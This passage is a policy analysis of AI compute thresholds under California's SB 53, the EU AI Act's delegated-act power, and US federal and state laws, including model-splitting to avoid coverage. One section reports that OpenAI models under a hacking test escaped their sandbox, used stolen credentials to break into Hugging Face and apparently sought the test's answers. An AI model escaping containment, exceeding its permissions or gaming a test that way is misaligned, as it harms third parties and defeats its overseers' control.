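Suppose a developer with no affiliates had $480 million in revenue in 2026 and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2027. That is twice California's compute threshold, so the company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training. It isn't a large frontier developer, because its revenue is $20 million below the $500 million threshold. The table is based on a summary of SB 53 on Mondaq.

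| Subject | Duties with $480 million in revenue | Added after a calendar year above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Release to third parties | Transparency report with a contact method, release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions | Results of catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Risk framework | None | Write, publish and follow one, and review it yearly |
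| Internal use | None | Send the state regular summaries of risk assessments |
| Safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No change |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The same for statements about following its framework |
| Employees | Don't retaliate against protected whistleblowers; tell staff about their rights | Provide an anonymous internal reporting process |
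| Main civil penalty | Doesn't apply | Up to $1 million per violation |

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) says all frontier developers need an internal reporting process. The Mondaq summary and Kwon and Casper both say this duty applies only to large developers, and Kwon and Casper cite the clause that imposes it.

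The developer's category depends on its sales in the preceding calendar year, so if it earns $900 million in 2027, it remains in the lighter category until 1 January 2028. It could train and release the model before then without publishing a risk framework. A company just below the $500 million line could also delay a $30 million contract from December to January and stay in the lighter category for another year, although few fast-growing companies would hold back sales for long to avoid this paperwork.

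The gap is widest if the same developer keeps its model in-house. It then doesn't have to provide a transparency report, because no third party has access to the model, or summaries of internal risk, because its revenue is too low. It must still report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but the state might not learn that the model exists unless something goes wrong. New York's registration requirement wouldn't help, because Kwon and Casper describe it as applying only to large frontier developers.

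### Splitting a product into several models

A developer can also divide a product's work among several models or components, each of which falls outside the law on its own. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines address this for high-risk systems, the AI Act's category for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. According to a summary on Mondaq, the Commission seeks to prevent circumvention by treating several systems as one if they have a combined purpose or if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

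A recruitment product might use one component to extract facts from applications, another to score them and a third to rank the candidates. Under the draft, the Commission would look at the whole product, which helps an employer choose between people, even if the supplier argued that the first component only processes documents. The same approach covers linked AI agents whose actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The text is still a draft, and the duties for the listed high-risk uses don't start until 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

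The Commission's counting guidelines contain no comparable rule for general-purpose models that work together. Under the guidelines, a developer adds up the compute of models whose parameters it merges, but not of separate models that only exchange text. Suppose a developer pre-trains five specialist models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP each and adds a small program that sends every question to the right one. Customers use a single assistant that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to build, but each model is below the European threshold. A very narrow specialist might not even count as general-purpose.

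The answer may differ if the five models share a base. The developer might spend 6 × 10^24 FLOP on one pre-training run and then 2 × 10^24 on each of five specialised copies. If all the later training belongs to the original model, the copies could count as one model with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. They could also count as five models with 8 × 10^24 each. The guidelines don't cover how to treat a model that branches. The American state laws also define coverage by the individual model, so the same question arises at their threshold of 10^26 operations.

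Splitting a model repeats some training, since separately trained models each have to learn the same basic language and facts. Developers still have ordinary reasons to split models or combine existing ones, such as sending easy questions to a cheaper model. There is no documented case of a developer dividing a model to stay below a compute threshold.

The Commission can't simply copy its high-risk rule. It makes sense for that rule to judge the purpose of a whole product, because several components can share one purpose, but compute is totalled separately for each model. A similar rule could add up the compute of all the models that a provider trains and supplies as one product. However, an ordinary assistant may also contain a speech recogniser, an image generator and a filter for abusive messages, and including these could push a harmless product over the threshold. The rule would therefore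 have to count only models that share the work of answering the same kinds of request.

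## Updating the European threshold by delegated act

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, without a new law. A delegated act is a measure by which the Commission amends or adds to non-essential parts of a law, under a power that the law grants. Companies and governments have been asking for a change since at least the first half of 2025. As of December 2026, the threshold still appears to be the one that legislators negotiated in 2023.

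### What the Commission may change

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds in the article's first two paragraphs and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary for the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art" (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*). The Commission must respond to technological developments, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

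Article 51(1) of the AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The 10^25 FLOP threshold in paragraph 2 only creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities, so a model as capable as the most advanced ones belongs in the category however little compute its training used. But without an official set of tests, its provider can easily argue that nobody has shown it to be that capable. The Commission could set those tests by delegated act, so its power over benchmarks may matter as much as its power over the compute threshold.

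Of the two examples of technological change, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise it if the law should cover only the most advanced models. The phrase "state of the art" suggests that the threshold should follow the frontier, but it doesn't make clear whether the frontier means the most capable models or the largest training runs.

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a delegated act may change only non-essential elements of a law, and the law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegated power. The EU's courts treat political choices between competing interests as essential, so Parliament and the Council (the national governments) must make those choices themselves. Changing the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 is safely within the power because Article 51(3) expressly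 mentions the thresholds. Removing the duty to evaluate systemic-risk models would be outside it. An exemption for companies with low revenue would very probably be outside it too, since Article 51(3) does not refer to company size.

It is less clear whether the Commission could replace the number with a formula, such as one-tenth of the compute used for the largest known training run. That would still be a compute threshold, and Article 51(3) doesn't require a fixed one. But the threshold would change whenever a developer finished a bigger run, and Parliament and the Council could object only once, to the formula itself. A provider facing a fine could argue that the Commission had given its power away to whichever developer did the largest training run. It would be safer for the Commission to use the formula internally and put the resulting number in a new delegated act each time.

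### From draft to binding number

Article 97 sets out the procedure. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, hosts a copy that shows the text before and after the 2026 amendments (*Chapter XI*).

The Commission begins by gathering evidence. Article 97 doesn't prescribe a particular study, but the Commission must be able to show that the change responds to technological developments. It must then consult experts designated by each member state, under a 2016 agreement between the EU institutions. The experts advise but don't vote. The Commission also normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.

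Once the Commission adopts the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. Each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If both tell the Commission early that they won't object, the act can take effect sooner. Neither can amend the text, so if the Commission chose 10^26 and Parliament preferred 3 × 10^25, Parliament would have to reject the act and hope the Commission adopted a new one with a threshold closer to its preference.

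Parliament can object to a delegated act only by a majority of all its members, at least 361 of 720, however many turn up to vote. The Council can object only with the support of at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A few governments could not block a change by themselves, whether France and Germany opposed a lower threshold or governments that wanted strict rules opposed a higher one. The risk of a veto therefore does little to explain why the Commission has not acted.

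The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use at least nine months before the period ends, by about the start of November 2028. The power renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before it expires.

Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, but revocation doesn't affect delegated acts already in force. If Parliament came to regret a threshold of 10^26, revoking the power would leave that threshold in place and prevent the Commission from correcting it. Parliament and the Council would then have to amend the AI Act to change it.

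### A calendar for a change in 2027

Suppose the Commission works quickly, starting to draft an act on 1 December 2026 and adopting it on 1 March 2027. It publishes the act a week after the objection period ends, and the act takes effect on the twentieth day after publication, the default in EU law.

| Step | Three-month objection period | Extended to six months |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and consultation begin | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
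| Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and Council | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Objection period ends | 1 June 2027 | 1 September 2027 |
| Publication | 8 June 2027 | 8 September 2027 |
| New threshold takes effect | 28 June 2027 | 28 September 2027 |

The whole process takes nearly seven months without an extension and nearly ten with one. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about half in seven months and by 60 per cent in ten. The Commission should therefore choose a threshold that suits the date the act will take effect, not the date its staff collected the evidence.

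The delegated act should also decide what happens to existing models, because Article 51(3) doesn't address them. If the threshold fell to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a provider already selling a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would meet the presumption. It would have two weeks to notify the Commission and might have no evaluations ready. The delegated act could avoid this by applying later to models already on the market. If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, a provider with a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would want to know whether it could stop its risk assessments immediately. The presumption would no longer apply, but the model might still have high-impact capabilities under Article 51(1).

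If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, the counting guidelines would need a matching revision. Their fallback test for a company that modifies a model of unknown size uses a third of 10^25 FLOP, which would make little sense beside the higher threshold.

### Guidelines and amendments compared

The Commission can also revise its guidelines, or propose that Parliament and the Council amend the Act.

| | Guidelines | Delegated act under Article 51(3) | Amendment of the Act |
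|---|---|---|---|
| What can change | The Commission's interpretation, such as which computation counts | The number, benchmarks and indicators | Anything, including the choice of compute as the measure |
| Who can stop it | Nobody in advance; the Court of Justice can later disagree | Parliament or the Council, by objecting | Parliament or the Council, since both must agree |
| Binds developers | No | Yes | Yes |
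| Time needed | Weeks or months | Three to six months after adoption, plus preparation | Eight months for the Digital Omnibus, often longer |

Guidelines are useful when an answer is urgent. The Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, 15 days before the duties began. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) describes the guidelines as an attempt to counter companies' criticism of the regulatory burden and give companies more clarity.

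Guidelines can't change the threshold, but they can change which models exceed it. In the first half of 2025, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, asked the Commission not to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. This exclusion would have brought the hypothetical model described earlier, with its total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold. The Commission declined. If it had agreed, Parliament would have had no formal opportunity to object, but providers couldn't have fully relied on the exclusion, because recital 111 of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts.

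Amending the Act allows much larger changes but reopens other arguments. The Digital Omnibus began mainly as a way to simplify the rules and delay those for high-risk systems. By March 2026, when the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collected remarks from 21 governments, the governments were also debating a Spanish proposal to ban systems that generate sexual images without consent. Finland warned that adding prohibited practices would delay the whole package, but the final law includes a ban of that kind. A government that wanted only a different compute threshold would have had to negotiate it alongside the other proposals.

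The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, about eight months after the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. That is slightly less time than the longer route in the calendar, but the calendar includes preparation, and the legislators were hurrying to finish before the high-risk rules applied in August. So a delegated act isn't always much faster than an amendment. Its main advantage is that Parliament and the Council consider a single question and can't add others.

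### The review that began in 2025

The lobbying paper of early 2025 also asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August. It argued that 10^25 would cover less capable models than legislators intended. It also acknowledged that a compute threshold could miss large gains made with little compute, so it proposed a capability test as an optional alternative. But providers who could choose between the two tests would pick whichever left their model outside the category, so the option would do little to cover capable models trained with less compute than the threshold.

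By late July the Commission was considering an update. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a way for providers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief governments on 18 September at a meeting of the European AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

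In a position paper dated 23 October 2025, Germany asked for new criteria for high-impact capabilities that would go beyond computing power, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. Unlike a higher compute threshold, new criteria could bring capable models that had used little compute into the category, as well as remove unimpressive ones.

The proposal of 19 November did not change the threshold. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the Commission had missed a chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*). The omission was consistent with the Commission's wish to keep the subjects separate, and the Commission could still change the threshold on its own by delegated act.

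In February 2026, an update to the threshold seemed to be getting closer. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note seen by MLex listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities for secondary legislation. The top priority was an implementing act on how the Commission would enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The note listed systemic-risk criteria among the "de-prioritised" items, but LexisNexis adds that it was unclear whether this ruled out action in 2026.

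The Commission would find it hard to review the threshold well without the criteria. Raising the threshold exempts outdated models but also capable ones trained efficiently, while lowering it covers both. To avoid both errors, the Commission needs another way to recognise capable models, which the criteria are meant to provide.

The Commission still hadn't committed to an update by 9 April 2026. That day, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. He presented the issue as an early test of whether the Act could adapt to the market and remain predictable.

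### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, which Parliament approved on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, didn't change the AI Act's systemic-risk provisions (European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). The published law, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), doesn't amend Articles 51 to 55 or Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating individual models. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also didn't suspend or delay the existing duties for general-purpose models.

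The legislators rewrote parts of Article 97 because they were giving the Commission new powers to adopt delegated acts on other subjects, but they kept its power over the compute threshold on the original terms. The Commission must use one of the new powers, in Article 2(13) on overlaps between the AI Act and product safety law, by 2 August 2027. The legislators set no deadline for using the power over the threshold.

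The threshold is almost certainly still 10^25 as of December 2026. When the Commission began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, its list of next steps covered the delayed high-risk rules and the new prohibitions but not the threshold (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). On 23 November the AI Act Service Desk still showed 10^25, in a version of the Act consolidated on 27 July. A delegated act adopted after 23 November could be in force by December only if Parliament and the Council had both taken just days to waive their right to object. The Commission may be preparing a draft, so a developer planning a training run for 2027 should check the EU's public register of delegated acts.

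### The technical options

The most detailed public advice to the Commission comes from the external study by Erben and colleagues for its Joint Research Centre. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position, and its recommendations date from 2025.

They recommend using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think the current threshold of 10^25 covers too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk, so they would raise it to 10^26. They also write that 10^25 may be reasonable, depending on the regulation's purpose.

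They would balance that purpose with the authority's resources and the cost to providers. More efficient algorithms may call for a lower threshold, but limited staff and society's adaptation to AI are reasons to raise it. Adaptation is a reason because a once-dangerous capability may matter less after people have built defences against it. Raising the threshold on that basis requires evidence about the defences, which neither a compute total nor a benchmark score provides.

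For later updates, they suggest linking the threshold to the frontier, reviewing it regularly, or both. It could stay at a tenth of the largest known training run, or it could follow the general growth in compute, which would make it less sensitive to one unusual project. If the Commission had set the threshold at 10^26 in mid-2025 and raised it four- to fivefold a year to match that growth, it would have reached between 8 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^27 by December 2026. By Anthropic's account, most of that year's Claude models stayed below 10^26, about a tenth of that threshold, so a rule designed to follow the frontier would have missed a good part of it.

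A regular review is less likely to go wrong in this way, because somebody has to look at the models before changing the number. Erben and colleagues recommend a review twice a year with input from technical experts, and the option of an extra review if something important happens. The reviewers would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient.

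Updating the threshold twice a year would suit the pace of the technology but would be awkward under Article 97. If Parliament or the Council extended the objection period, the next review would be due before the previous change took effect. The Commission could still review the evidence every six months but adopt a new threshold only when the old one was clearly wrong, for example by a factor of three or more. Developers would then know roughly how much error the Commission would tolerate.

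Evidence on algorithms is also expensive to collect. Researchers can measure how much a training method contributes by training a model with and without it, which is called an ablation study. Erben and colleagues describe the cost as prohibitive and ask whether the authorities could set aside resources for targeted studies. Without such studies, the Commission has to rely on small experiments, outside estimates and what developers choose to disclose.

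The paper that recommended 10^26 acknowledges that its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, before reasoning models appeared. That is a good reason to treat 10^26 as advice for 2025, which the Commission now has to check again.

### Whether to raise the threshold to 10^26

The European presumption has no revenue test, so a small company that spends about $7 million on computing, at 2024 prices, can be subject to the full risk duties even if its model is far behind the best ones. These duties are heavier than the reports that the American states require. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would relieve many such companies and let the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, concentrate on fewer providers. This argument was strong in 2025, when nearly all frontier models seemed likely to exceed 10^26 soon.

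Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026 considerably weakens the case for a threshold of 10^26, even though some of the company's models might exceed that figure under the Commission's counting rules. The reason for recommending the threshold was to identify the most advanced models, and it would fail to do that if even a few of the best are below it.

The table below applies three versions of the rule to four invented models. The last column assumes that the Commission uses its other power under Article 51(3) to publish benchmarks for high-impact capabilities.

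| Model | Threshold of 10^25 | Threshold of 10^26 | 10^26 with benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated model, 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk | No presumption | Outside, if it scores poorly |
| Efficient frontier model, 7 × 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk | No presumption | Covered after testing |
| Frontier model from a very large run, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
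| Distilled model with frontier abilities, 8 × 10^24 FLOP | No presumption | No presumption | Covered after testing |

A threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would classify the first two models correctly, but the Commission can't rely on efficient models always using more compute than outdated ones. If the efficient model had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, any threshold that covered it would also cover the outdated one.

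Benchmarks could distinguish the two models regardless of how much compute each used in training, but they share the weaknesses of all capability tests, including that results arrive late. The Commission would no longer get notice of the efficient frontier model before or during training, as it does now. It could partly make up for this by asking for forecasts or for results from early versions, though neither is very reliable.

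Based on the evidence available in December 2026, the Commission shouldn't raise the threshold to 10^26 without adding benchmarks. In the meantime, it would be safer to keep 10^25 and make it quicker for providers of outdated models to rebut the presumption. Neither approach would help with the distilled model. The main burden of keeping 10^25 would fall on smaller providers that have to gather evidence about models that raise little concern, and on the officials who have to read it.

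### Why the power has gone unused

The Commission hasn't explained publicly why it has kept the old number, so its reasons have to be inferred. Lobbying doesn't easily explain the decision, because most of the documented pressure on the threshold itself is for raising it. The resistance is to deregulation more generally. Armangau quotes BEUC, the European consumer organisation, which saw the Omnibus as deregulation almost entirely for the benefit of large technology companies, and describes opposition from members of Parliament on the left and in the centre. Raising the threshold during those negotiations might have looked like another concession to the same companies, and lowering it would have angered the governments that wanted relief.

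Legal certainty is also a reason to wait, at least for a while. Providers spent 2025 and 2026 preparing for enforcement at 10^25 FLOP, and a change just before August 2026 would have altered who had to comply. But a threshold that everyone expects to change gives companies little certainty. A developer planning a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP can't tell whether it should budget for the full risk duties in 2028.

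Staffing probably matters too. The Omnibus put the AI Office in charge of many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It also requires the office to answer certain requests from national authorities within four months. The legislators added that the office should receive "adequate resources", but left the amount to the normal budget process. A small team with new enforcement work may reasonably put off a technical review that could take months and that few people would welcome.

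The lack of a deadline strengthens all these reasons. The Commission has to produce the delegated acts on product safety by 2 August 2027 and guidance on monitoring high-risk systems by 2 September 2027, but it can always postpone updating the threshold. LexisNexis explains that the Commission can decide when to adopt secondary measures if the law doesn't specify a time.

A deadline would also be easier to enforce in court. Sweden sued the Commission for missing a 2013 deadline for delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, and in 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. Parliament or a government could try a similar case over the compute threshold, since under Article 51(3) the Commission "shall" update it when necessary. But the challenger would first have to persuade the court that a new number had become "necessary", and the Commission could reply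 that experts disagree on whether the number should go up or down.

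## Updating thresholds in the United States

The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law but has not yet done so. American policymakers have designed several other ways to keep a threshold current. President Biden's executive order set a default number that a federal agency could replace. SB 1047 would have let a California agency reset the number, while under SB 53 another agency only gives yearly advice. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would give a federal regulator broad rulemaking powers. None of these mechanisms has changed a threshold yet, so the evidence about them comes mostly from how far each one progressed.

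### Executive Order 14110 and its temporary number

The order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to define which models and computing clusters companies had to report, and to update the definition regularly. Until the department issued its definition, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They also had to report any cluster in a single data centre that could perform 10^20 operations per second and whose machines exchanged data at more than 100 gigabits per second.

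Because there was a default, reporting could begin before officials had finished the technical work. In late January 2024, the White House said that the Commerce Department was already requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

Commerce published its own conditions as a proposed rule in September 2024. It kept the White House's main threshold of 10^26 for models, but dropped the lower threshold for biological models and raised the connection speed for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. Companies would have had to report every quarter on the training runs and clusters they planned for the next six months. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

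The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, but Commerce hadn't issued a final rule when Trump took office and revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A final rule would have been somewhat safer, because the department would have had to repeal it separately, but it probably wouldn't have lasted long. Three days after the revocation, Trump told agencies to review everything they had done under the order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy.

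The order lasted less than 15 months, but California, New York and Illinois have since written its default threshold of 10^26 operations into their statutes. The White House had chosen that number as a stopgap until an agency could set a better one. The three states adopted it without giving an agency the power to replace it.

### SB 1047 and the power to reset a threshold

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, had two compute thresholds. Each came with a cost condition, based on the average market price of cloud computing when training began.

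| Model | Compute until 2027 | Cost of that compute | What the agency could change from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly trained | More than 10^26 operations | More than $100 million | The compute figure |
| Made by fine-tuning a covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | More than $10 million | The compute figure |

Starting in 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set both compute thresholds by regulation and updated them every year. If the agency had missed the deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force until it adopted a regulation, according to the bill's text as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

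An earlier version of the bill gave the job to a new Frontier Model Division under a Board of Frontier Models, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final bill dropped the division but kept the board, and the agency would have needed the board's approval for its regulations. The governor and legislative leaders would have chosen the board's nine members, including people from the AI industry, the open-source community and AI safety research.

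The agency's power was much weaker than it looks, because it could change the compute threshold but not the dollar amounts. Raising the compute threshold could have had a real effect. But at the 2024 prices used earlier, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so a training run at 10^26 already cost too little to qualify, and lowering the threshold would have changed nothing. If the agency had lowered it to 3 × 10^25 to catch an efficient frontier model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations, the model would still have been outside the law because its training would have cost only about $49 million.

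The yearly inflation adjustment would have made this worse by raising the dollar amounts while computing got cheaper. The fine-tuning line left slightly more room. At those prices 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so the agency could have cut the figure by roughly half before the $10 million condition took over. (An earlier draft had tried to solve the problem with a performance test instead.)

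Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his objection that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give people "a false sense of security". The agency's power would not have fixed this, for the reason given above. Covering a cheap but dangerous model would have required another vote of the legislature.

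### SB 53's yearly review

The same argument arose over SB 53 a year later. In July 2025 the bill still let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly's (2025) analysis of that version. By September the bill no longer included this power. A later California Assembly analysis lists the removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with dropping mandatory audits and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

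The remaining provision requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented this as the law's way of staying responsive, and the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the statute as "designed to evolve".

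The department's remit is broader than the one in SB 1047. It can recommend a different measure as well as a different number, and the statute does not bar it from proposing new dollar amounts. It must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and consult academics, companies, the open-source community and other public bodies. It must also prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. These are good criteria, and they favour compute over capability tests, which would do badly on all three.

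The statute also says that the definition of a frontier model should cover models "at the frontier", so the department faces the same ambiguity as the European Commission. If "the frontier" means the most capable models, Anthropic's disclosure of 4 December suggests that the 10^26 threshold is too high. But the department had little time to check the disclosure, which came only four weeks before the first recommendations were due.

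The weakness is that the legislature can ignore the advice. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that broadly likes the law, doubts whether the department can repeatedly persuade lawmakers. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, half as fast as Ho and colleagues' central estimate for language models. Even at that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 40 per cent between yearly reports.

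### What California did after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service, reached the internet, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

On 18 September Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services to recommend changes to state law by 16 November. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that some of the measures he asked about were in the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The agencies had to consider independent auditors working inside AI companies, outside checks on the companies' safety frameworks, a "kill switch" for emergencies, and a longer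 list of incidents that companies must report. Asianet Newsable gives the same list. Neither account lists the compute threshold among the order's subjects.

Newsom released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November, according to Random Lengths News. (UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates it to 16 November, the deadline in the order.) The Government Operations Agency prepared it with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Gillian Hadfield and Jason Goldman. It recommends that the state should:

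- set minimum safety and security standards and license independent organisations to test companies against them;
- be able to order the immediate shutdown of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat;
- require reports of more kinds of incident, and cut the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours;
- be able to limit how far companies use AI to develop new AI.

The three accounts of the report in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Random Lengths News and UA.News list no change to the 10^26 threshold and no measure to replace it. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, says the report does address the threshold and found that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident out of scope. None of the three accounts includes that finding.

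The November report is separate from SB 53's yearly review, though the two are easy to confuse, particularly because the Department of Technology is part of the Government Operations Agency. The report answered a one-off order about incidents, audits and shutdowns. Publishing it did not satisfy the statute's standing requirement for a yearly review, which deals specifically with who the law covers.

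### Whether the threshold left the break-in out of scope

KQED explained the gap differently in July, pointing to SB 53's requirement of death, injury or catastrophic harm and to an exclusion for the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is slightly narrower than that, because it belongs to the clause on models that deceive their developer and covers tests designed to elicit deception, while OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. But KQED's main point about the harm requirement holds, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the law's definition of a catastrophe.

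McCandlish's explanation and KQED's can both be right. SB 53 requires a report only if the company is a frontier developer, the model involved is a frontier model, and the event is on the statute's list. OpenAI has almost certainly trained at least one model that makes it a frontier developer, but the event was not on the list. Outsiders can only guess whether GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased model that took part each took more than 10^26 operations to train, which would make them frontier models. If both did, the compute threshold did not contribute to the gap.

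According to Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the report would make companies disclose any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. If the legislature adopts that change but keeps the duty tied to frontier models, a company won't have to report a break-in by a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. The state could avoid this, without first settling on a better number, by requiring covered companies to report incidents involving any capable model they develop.

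The report's other proposals make the old definition more important. Wiblin describes minimum standards and continuous outside evaluation for every large frontier company. If the legislature writes these duties using SB 53's existing categories, a rich company that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations would be exempt from all of them, and perhaps from the shutdown power too. A wrong threshold currently means that the public misses a few disclosures, but under the new proposals it could determine whether the state can intervene in an emergency.

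One proposal that could help with the threshold itself is for companies to tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. Officials now have to rely on outside estimates and voluntary statements like McCandlish's. A company could report the shares without the total computing power used for any particular model, but a legislature could easily ask for both. Wiblin warns that companies might relabel their work to stay under a limit on AI research, and they might also do so to avoid reporting it on a form that asked only about "frontier" training.

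### How long a change would take in California

The legislature returned on 7 December 2026. A recommendation that the Department of Technology makes by 1 January 2027 could become law in the same three ways that Wiblin describes for the November proposals.

| Route | Votes needed | When the change applies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill passed in 2027 | Simple majority | January 2028 |
| Urgency measure | Two-thirds of both houses | On signature |
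| Special session called by the governor | Simple majority | About three months after the session ends |

If efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations when the department reports would take about 3.3 × 10^25 by the time the new definition took effect through the ordinary route. The department should therefore recommend a figure for 2028 and explain the forecast behind it.

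Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, so an urgency measure is possible, though Wiblin expects the two-thirds requirement to make the strongest rules harder to pass. Political attention is also on other measures. When Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the November report, he named standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. A bill on those measures could also include a technical change to a definition if someone proposes it.

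In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of which companies the law should cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. They see the statute mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. On that view, a yearly recommendation without legal force is a reasonable start if the legislature acts on what it learns.

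### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois also wrote the 10^26 threshold into their statutes, and an agency can't change a statutory number by regulation unless the statute allows it. The two legislatures can follow a recommendation from California but don't have to.

New York has already changed its definition once, adopting California's in March 2026, about three months after the governor signed the original law. A legislature can evidently act quickly when the governor makes agreeing to a change a condition of signing. New York made this change to address her objections and make the rules uniform, not because of new evidence about models.

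Under the Illinois constitution, a bill passed after 31 May can't take effect before 1 June of the following year unless three-fifths of each house vote for an earlier date. If California changed its threshold in an autumn special session, Illinois might be unable to match it for many months.

Keeping definitions uniform across states can also delay updates. Companies complain when definitions differ, and a state that changes its definition alone will get the most complaints, so each state has a reason to wait for the others. California would probably have to go first because only its review has a set date.

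### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The initials stand for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that they had published in June and later split into separate bills.

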